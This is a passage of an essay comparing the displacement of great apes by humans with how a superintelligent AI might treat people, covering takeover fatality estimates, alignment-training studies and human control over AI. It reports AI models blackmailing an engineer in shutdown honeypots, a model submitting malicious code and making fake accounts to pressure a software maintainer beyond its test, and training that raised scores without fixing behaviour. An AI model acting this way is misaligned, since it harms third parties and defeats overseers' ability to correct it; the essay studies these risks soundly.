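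Humans could be useful to AI in the same indirect way. An AI with no interest in people might keep them alive if someone else rewarded it. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that aliens or other AI systems might care enough about humans to offer such a reward. Nobody knows whether any that care exist, or whether they would choose to spend their resources on humans.

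### Elon Musk's chimpanzees

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, argued in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI built to understand the universe would want to see what became of humanity. Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe but are not expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people had set up protected zones for chimpanzees, and that humans could exterminate them all but "we've chosen not to do so".

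Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes an earlier, bleaker remark of his, that *Homo sapiens* had pushed the other primates "into a very small habitat" and that machines could do the same to people. The two remarks are compatible, since losing most of its land can be the reason a species has protected zones.

Official protection is also weaker than Musk's answer suggests. Marahoué National Park in Côte d'Ivoire has lost all its chimpanzees since 1990. Most great apes live outside protected areas, and many of those have survived because nobody has yet wanted their forest enough to take it. People have chosen to protect some chimpanzees but have never made one overall decision about the species.

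Musk's argument that AI would preserve humans depends more on curiosity than on kindness. When Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk answered that they were more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that they were less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk said that most of what colonises the galaxy will be robots, and that by eliminating humanity an AI would add only a tiny number of identical robots while losing the chance to see how humans develop. This does not fully answer Patel's objection, because the AI might replace people with something new instead.

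Curiosity has helped some apes. Fossey's research station drew attention to the Virunga gorillas, and scientists' presence has probably kept ape populations alive at several other sites. But Alfred Russel Wallace also went to Borneo out of curiosity, and he collected orangutans mostly by shooting them. Curious observers can also learn a lot without needing a large population, as researchers have by studying a few chimpanzee communities for decades.

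Musk presents his hope as a matter of probability. He said Grok would not necessarily follow its mission, but that trying to give it good values was better than not trying.

### A drive to preserve nature

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, they respond in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy* to the hope that AI might protect people as conservationists protect wildlife. Their main objection is that the human wish to preserve nature is a peculiarity of human minds. They expect AI to end up with strange desires of its own, so they see no reason for it to share this one.

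They also doubt that people would enjoy being the object of such a wish. Humans prefer to save the parts of nature they find beautiful or interesting. Pandas have many defenders, but few people noticed when the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out. Many people would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills half a million children a year.

Great apes, like pandas, appeal to people. They look like us, care for their young for years and appear in many films, so they are a favourable test of whether human concern can protect a species. Yet five of the seven great ape species are Critically Endangered. An AI with a similarly weak wish to preserve nature might also protect humans poorly, and it might not find humans as appealing as people find apes.

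Concern can also lead the stronger party to change what it preserves. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living animals from the inside. People with the right technology might keep the flies but alter them so they no longer caused pain. An AI might find some human states of mind just as repellent, and breed people who could not feel lonely or enjoy music.

The reply shows that human conservation is poor evidence for whether AI will be kind or indifferent. An AI that learned from human writing can pick up traits otherwise found only in humans, and how often this happens depends on how companies train it.

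### AI that cares a little

Much of the disagreement is about AI that cares very little but not zero. In a discussion of MIRI's introduction to AI risk, one participant argued that people already make small sacrifices for monkeys. World output is around $100 trillion a year, so a billionth of it is

$100,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = $100,000

People certainly spend more than that on monkeys. The participant thought that a similar share of an AI's resources could easily prevent human extinction, and saw about a 40% chance that AIs that seized power would care at least that much. Adding the chance that someone else would pay the AI to spare people, the participant thought humans were more likely to survive than to go extinct.

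Conservationists spent more than $1 billion on orangutans between 2000 and 2019, yet all three species declined. That spending comes to over $50 million a year, or more than half a millionth of world output, hundreds of times the share in the monkey example. The money had to compete with the profits from palm oil and timber, and it could not stop every hunter. Whether a billionth is enough therefore depends on what survival costs.

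Greenblatt thinks a superintelligence would give up very little by keeping people alive. Doing so would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Over the long run, it would lose much less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

However, a billionth of everything an AI could reach might still be a whole galaxy. An AI that valued each additional galaxy as much as the last would give one up for humanity only if it valued human survival more than a galaxy. Slight concern for humans would therefore secure a small share only if it was stronger than the AI's interest in using that share for something else.

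Greenblatt puts the chance that AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20%. The chance that the motive exists and suffices is then

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70%. He gives several reasons why it might not suffice. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it. Rival AIs might be racing to expand, so that any one that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or an AI might simply never get around to such a minor priority, as people and organisations often do not.

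After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would wipe out humanity. Deaths during the takeover itself, and AIs that actively wanted people dead or greatly altered, bring the total chance of extinction to about 25%. He expects about 35% of people to die in the cases where humanity survives, so the expected share of deaths is

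0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

These figures all assume that AI has already taken power against its developers' intentions, so they are not estimates of how likely that is. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. The inputs are personal judgements, and the results are no more reliable than those judgements. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%.

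One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader thought that training an AI to care about humans for their own sake would require so much to go right that the AI would probably not seize power. If training went partly wrong, the AI might instead want something that only resembled human welfare, such as crude simulated people who praised it all day.

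The two sides differ most on how easily concern could arise. Greenblatt thinks imperfect training could easily leave an AI with a small amount of it, while his critic thinks concern for the right thing is hard to produce in any amount.

### How a species can survive while most of its members die

An AI might care that humanity exists without caring much how many people there are. Suppose it values the survival of any human population at 100 units, values each million people at a further 0.1, and gives up 1 unit to house and feed each million. Keeping the first million gains it

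100 + 0.1 − 1 = 99.1

An AI could have real concern for humanity and still keep only one million of eight billion people, or one in 8,000, if keeping each further million took resources it valued ten times as much as those people. Humanity would survive, but almost nobody alive at the time would benefit.

Human concern for apes focuses partly on preventing extinction. Conservation law and fundraising give this goal great weight, and donors respond more strongly to a species' last few hundred animals than they did to the loss of its first half. Intensive protection of the Virunga gorillas began late, and the Tapanuli orangutan survives in a small part of its former range.

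Those who care only slightly also tend to help where they give up the least. Governments have often created parks on land that farmers did not want. Redwood Research's notes describe an equivalent for people, in which an AI boils the oceans and destroys the living world but keeps humans in a shelter. It could also scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. Keeping Earth habitable would take more than either, though still probably less than a billionth. An AI that cared just enough to provide the shelter would save humans but not their habitat.

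Greenblatt's critic describes how an AI could also spare everyone alive but give them nothing more. Suppose the AI loses 1 point for each living person it kills, gains 1,000 points from each star it uses itself, and gains only 10 from each star it gives to people. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up the solar system to spare them. But it would never give them another star, because it would gain 990 fewer points than by using that star itself.

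Different ape populations have met with neglect, hunting and concern at the same time. A person who cares about gorillas may live thousands of kilometres from the person who sets the snare. Likewise, if many AI systems shared the world, those that cared about humans might fail to restrain the rest.

### Survival without control

Several people who expect humanity to survive do not expect it to stay in charge. Under permanent disempowerment, people would live on, perhaps comfortably, but never again decide what happens to their civilisation. Musk told Patel that it would be foolish to assume people could control AI with a million times their combined intelligence. Smith (2026) writes in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that, with the arrival of AI, humanity has lost most of its control over its own destiny.

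Whether this outcome would be good is a separate dispute. The participant who gave the 40% estimate thought it would still be a catastrophe, because people would lose nearly everything the future could have held. The commenter who had raised the apes' lost habitat replied that some wolves' descendants now sleep on sofas, but a wolf of 20,000 years ago would not have chosen to become a dog.

Others are less troubled, because giving humans a good life could take a superintelligence few more resources than keeping them barely alive. Cruelty to animals is often a by-product of getting something from them, as with factory farming or the capture of infant apes. An AI that had no use for people would have no such reason to mistreat them. On this view, once an AI had decided to give people some land and energy, it would have little reason to stop them from living well.

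People in the niche would still depend on the AI's idea of living well. If Kerley and colleagues are right, managers who cared about the European bison still kept it in forest, a poor habitat for it, because that was where they had found it. Unlike the bison, people could tell an AI that it was wrong about them, but without any control they could not make it act on what they said.

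## Where the comparison between apes and humans fails

People are building AI on purpose and own the machines it runs on, whereas the apes had no part in making the species that displaced them. Either fact about people could disprove the last premise of the argument from the apes, that only neglect would hold AI back. There are also objections to using the apes' history as a guide to AI at all.

### Training AI to care about people

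If developers could reliably give AI concern for people, a human niche would not have to depend on neglect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far such training generalizes. They placed older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in "honeypots", fictional situations that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. In one, a model facing shutdown learns of an engineer's affair and could use it for blackmail.

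The team first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down very similar temptations, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

Training on a very different kind of example reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots just as much, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. In these examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on imitation honeypots. This is encouraging because developers can't rehearse every situation a powerful AI might meet.

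But when the team trained models simply to behave well in honeypot-like situations, test scores improved while misbehaviour in separate audits did not fall. A developer could easily mistake the better scores for safety. Misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of the good conduct belonged to a trained character rather than to the model as a whole. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent AI, which means giving it the aims its developers intend, is still an unsolved problem.

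Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical final training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Developers can use this to shape a model, but it also means that good examples alone don't determine what a model learns from them.

AI can help with the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Researchers could already measure all ten failures with public tests. But the danger that matters most to a human niche is that AI might try to undermine human control, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence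 about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure this danger.

A model can also correctly say that an action is wrong and take it anyway. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and gave it access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

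The institute later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately, it often called such an attack harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often described the scenario as a test. The original test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release. Those safeguards are a reason to worry less about today's products, but a model's concern for people would have to hold without them.

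In December, Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results from May, in which some training carried over and some didn't. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to check.

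In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked from that report alone. If they are right, most of the present safety will disappear as models improve.

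Alignment researchers have some hope but are not confident. The researcher evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about later ones. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, gives a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. That estimate is a guess, and a lasting human niche would need these methods, or better ones, to keep working long after that point.

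### The power people start with

The fourth reason a protected niche may last is the weaker party's own power, and apes have had very little of it. A gorilla can charge a ranger, but gorillas never owned the rangers' rifles. People own the chips, data centres and power stations that AI needs, and they have courts, police and armies.

An AI that cared only about its own gain would leave people's place alone as long as

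chance that people stop it × what it would then lose > gain from taking the place

Suppose an AI has 1,000 units at stake and would gain 100 by taking over people's land. If people have a 20% chance of shutting it down, it can expect to lose 200, so it holds off. If the chance falls to 5%, it can expect to lose only 50, and the land is worth taking. The chance could fall without a fight, for example because people let AI run the power stations when it ran them better.

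The weaker side does not always need to be as clever as the stronger one. A comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats a rational opponent, however clever, because the opponent's best move is then to swerve. People could try something similar with data centres that shut down automatically if an AI crossed a fixed line. The threat would work only while the AI could not disable the shutdown, and AI systems could make binding threats of their own.

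How long human power lasts therefore depends on how much of it people hand over. AI leaders disagreed publicly about this in November 2026. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

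Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is clear when AI drives one car, but less clear when it also balances the electricity grid, screens court cases, pays pensions and directs drones, because much of governing consists of such tasks. People might keep every formal right to decide and still be unable to run the institutions that carry out their decisions. If only AI systems could enforce property law, landowners would depend on AI's concern for them rather than on human power.

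People's ability to run a service after switching off its AI is a better test of human control than who signs the orders. Competition makes that ability hard to keep. A company that keeps trained human staff in reserve has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and an army that waits for human approval may react more slowly. People could lose power this way even if nobody in the November dispute favoured surrender.

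Apes never faced such a choice, so the comparison fails on human power. Nobody knows how long that power will last, and it is the one protection that people can weaken without any AI acting against them.

### A step that happens only once

Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the most important differences between humans and chimpanzees cannot recur between AI and humans, although many writers imagine that AI will stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. Humans have symbolic language, which chimpanzees lack, and they improve on the inventions of earlier generations in a way that other tool-using animals do not. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences. An AI might understand physics better than people do, but it could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

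In Vinding's account, the step from apes to humans was as much cultural as biological. Early humans probably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but nobody could teach it to them. Their descendants gained power over chimpanzees through thousands of years of shared learning. Vinding therefore doubts that a better "brain" would suddenly put a single machine far ahead of everyone else.

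Vinding also uses chess to argue that the human range of ability is wide. Beginners have a rating of about 300, the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3600. The best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But the rating system also predicts results:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

With a gap of 718 points, Carlsen would score about 1.6% against a perfect player, counting a draw as half a win. Vinding does not claim that chess is a fair model of other abilities, but even if it were, being close to the top of the scale would be little comfort in a contest.

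The comparison fails if it implies that AI must be as incomprehensible to people as politics is to a chimpanzee. People can work out what an AI would need, what physics allows it to do and what might go wrong. This gives them a chance to act in advance, which apes never had because they could not read a planter's map.

People have repeatedly taken land from other people who had the same basic capacities. The Batwa of Bwindi had language, culture and technology, and could understand what the Ugandan government was doing when it removed them. Native Americans also had all three, and lost most of their territory. Differences of degree in numbers, weapons and organisation were enough to dispossess them. Unlike apes, dispossessed people could use language to demand their land back, and some Batwa at Kahuzi-Biega returned to theirs.

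Speed could make a difference of degree very large. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else lives normally. After 12 waking days, a year has passed and the sleeper is hopelessly behind. Another commenter notes that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes.

The argument from the apes also applies to a gradual takeover. Orangutans lost their range over thousands of years, and most of the visible damage on Borneo took a century or two. A slow shift in power would give people more time to respond, but it could still leave them with a much smaller place in the world.

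### Chimpanzees beside leopards

The LessWrong post objects that humans and chimpanzees are a sample of one. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than the lions and leopards they live beside, but these predators sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't control the local ecosystem or reshape it for their own purposes. If greater intelligence reliably brought dominance, chimpanzees should have some. The writer, who calls the post "underinformed musings", knows of no general pattern in which the smarter animal wins, and suggests that humans crossed some threshold that other animals have not. That leaves open whether another threshold lies between humans and AI.

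Commenters propose several candidates for the human threshold, including learning by imitation reliably enough for knowledge to build up over generations, storing food, building shelter, and making weapons better than any animal's claws. Another comment quotes the writer David Chapman as saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That may be true of the earliest humans, but the gap opened well before writing or farming. No ape has regularly hunted people, while people at Niah Cave were probably eating orangutans 45,000 years ago.

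The suggested thresholds for AI include living indefinitely and making copies that share one goal. Nobody can tell from the history of animals whether these would matter as much as human culture did. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* thus removes the support for a simple rule that the more intelligent side wins. The argument about neglect depends instead on what the stronger party can use and what stops it. A chimpanzee has little use for a leopard's hunting ground and no tools to take it with, while humans have found a use for almost everything.

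### Harm without a drive to dominate

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, argues that people wrongly equate intelligence with dominance. He says humans evolved a drive to dominate because they are social animals with hierarchies, and that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves share this drive. He cites orangutans, which are not social in the same way, as intelligent animals without it. He expects developers to build AI without the drive too, so that AI systems will be like a politician's brilliant staff who don't want the politician's job.

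The example is imperfect because male orangutans do fight one another, but it also points to the best reply. The people who cleared the orangutans' forest mostly wanted timber and palm oil, not power over orangutans, so plantation managers with no drive to rule would still have cleared it.

The same thing happened on a small scale in the 2026 tests. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data, and it treated a stranger's software project as a means to that end. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that incident and three others partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, neither of which requires an AI to want power.

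LeCun's stronger claim is that developers will make AI subservient. A subservient AI might leave people's land alone, as a good employee leaves an employer's property alone. But the claim has to be judged on the evidence about training. The loyalty of politicians' advisers doesn't show how a much more powerful AI would behave, because human staff also fear losing their salaries and being arrested.

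### Animals that multiplied beside people

The living great apes are survivors, so studying only them makes coexistence with humans look easier than it was. The hominins most like *Homo sapiens*, such as Neanderthals, are extinct, and so are the orangutans of mainland Asia and Java.

The choice of apes can equally make coexistence look too hard. All seven species breed slowly, while rats, which do not, have followed people almost everywhere. The largest share of a population that people can kill each year without making it shrink is

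1 − 1 ÷ yearly growth factor

The growth factor is the number of animals at the end of a good year for each one at the start, and it determines what share of a population can be lost each year without the population shrinking. Apes that could grow by 1.5% a year can lose only about 1.5%, while rats that could triple in a year can lose two thirds. A human population growing at 3% a year, which is fast, could lose only about 2.9%. People are therefore much closer to apes than to rats in how much loss they can sustain, and in many countries they already have too few children to replace themselves.

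Rats are the best counterexample to the claim that neglect is temporary. People have poisoned them for centuries and still live with them. Rats eat scraps, hide well and recover quickly, so killing every last one in a city would be harder than putting up with them. But humans are large and conspicuous and need a lot of food, so they would have trouble living unnoticed on an AI economy's leftovers.

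Because cattle are useful to people, there are roughly 1.5 billion of them, thousands of times the number of great apes. But people decide when they breed, what they eat and when they die. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, offered farmers little that a cow didn't provide more easily, and it died out in Poland in 1627. Chickens are even more numerous than cattle, but most of those raised for meat live only about six weeks.

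Dogs generally have better lives than cows, partly because people have bred them for thousands of years to suit human households. Their success depends on usefulness and affection, so it is not evidence that a stronger species' neglect of a weaker one can last. It does show that a weaker species can become numerous beside a stronger one. But the hope for a human niche also includes a life that people would recognise as their own, and neither cows nor dogs kept the life of their wild ancestors.

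Someone who compared humans to cattle would predict a large, controlled human population, while someone who compared them to the aurochs would predict extinction. The apes fall somewhere in between. Without a reason to think that AI's relation to people would resemble one of these cases more than another, we can't estimate a probability from the animals that people have lived with.

### A rival that needs no forest

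Unlike farmers, AI does not need fertile land. Its data centres could run in deserts or at sea, and perhaps eventually in orbit. If AI spread to such places first, people might keep their farms and cities for a long time.

The needs that apes share with humans have helped protect them. Humans and gorillas breathe the same air and can live at similar temperatures, so people could not make the atmosphere unbreathable for gorillas without killing themselves. AI systems do not need breathable air, and they might run better without oxygen or moisture, which corrode metal. Unlike even the most careless logging company, an AI would not have to depend on a planet where large animals can live.

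The same difference removes a danger that apes face, since a computer can't give a person a cold.

If AI spread elsewhere first, people could also be weaker relative to it by the time it turned to their land. Europe industrialised thousands of kilometres from the nearest orangutan, and that distance protected orangutans for a while. But by the time Europeans sought timber and rubber in Borneo, they had guns, steamships and money that nobody in the forest could match. Machines that spread in the desert or in orbit, away from people, might similarly grow beyond human control. The delay would help people only if they used it to secure some other protection.

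### Which objections matter most

The comparison between apes and humans fails as long as people can cut off an AI's electricity, because something other than neglect then restrains it. People can do this for now, so the comparison describes a possible future rather than the present. It would also fail for as long as AI reliably cared about people. The evidence from 2026 shows that training can change how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, but not that it can do so dependably in AI more powerful than its makers.

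Vinding's point about language and culture, the fact that leopards prey on chimpanzees, and the biased selection of cases all weaken the argument. They rule out a law that the more intelligent species always wins, and they make any percentage based on the apes' fate worthless. But they don't rule out the mechanism, in which a stronger party finds a use for the land a weaker one lives on.

LeCun's distinction between intelligence and dominance does not rule out AI displacing people through land use, since most of the people who displaced apes were not trying to rule them. AI could also displace people without needing forest in particular, though this difference may change which places it would take first and how long people would have to prepare.
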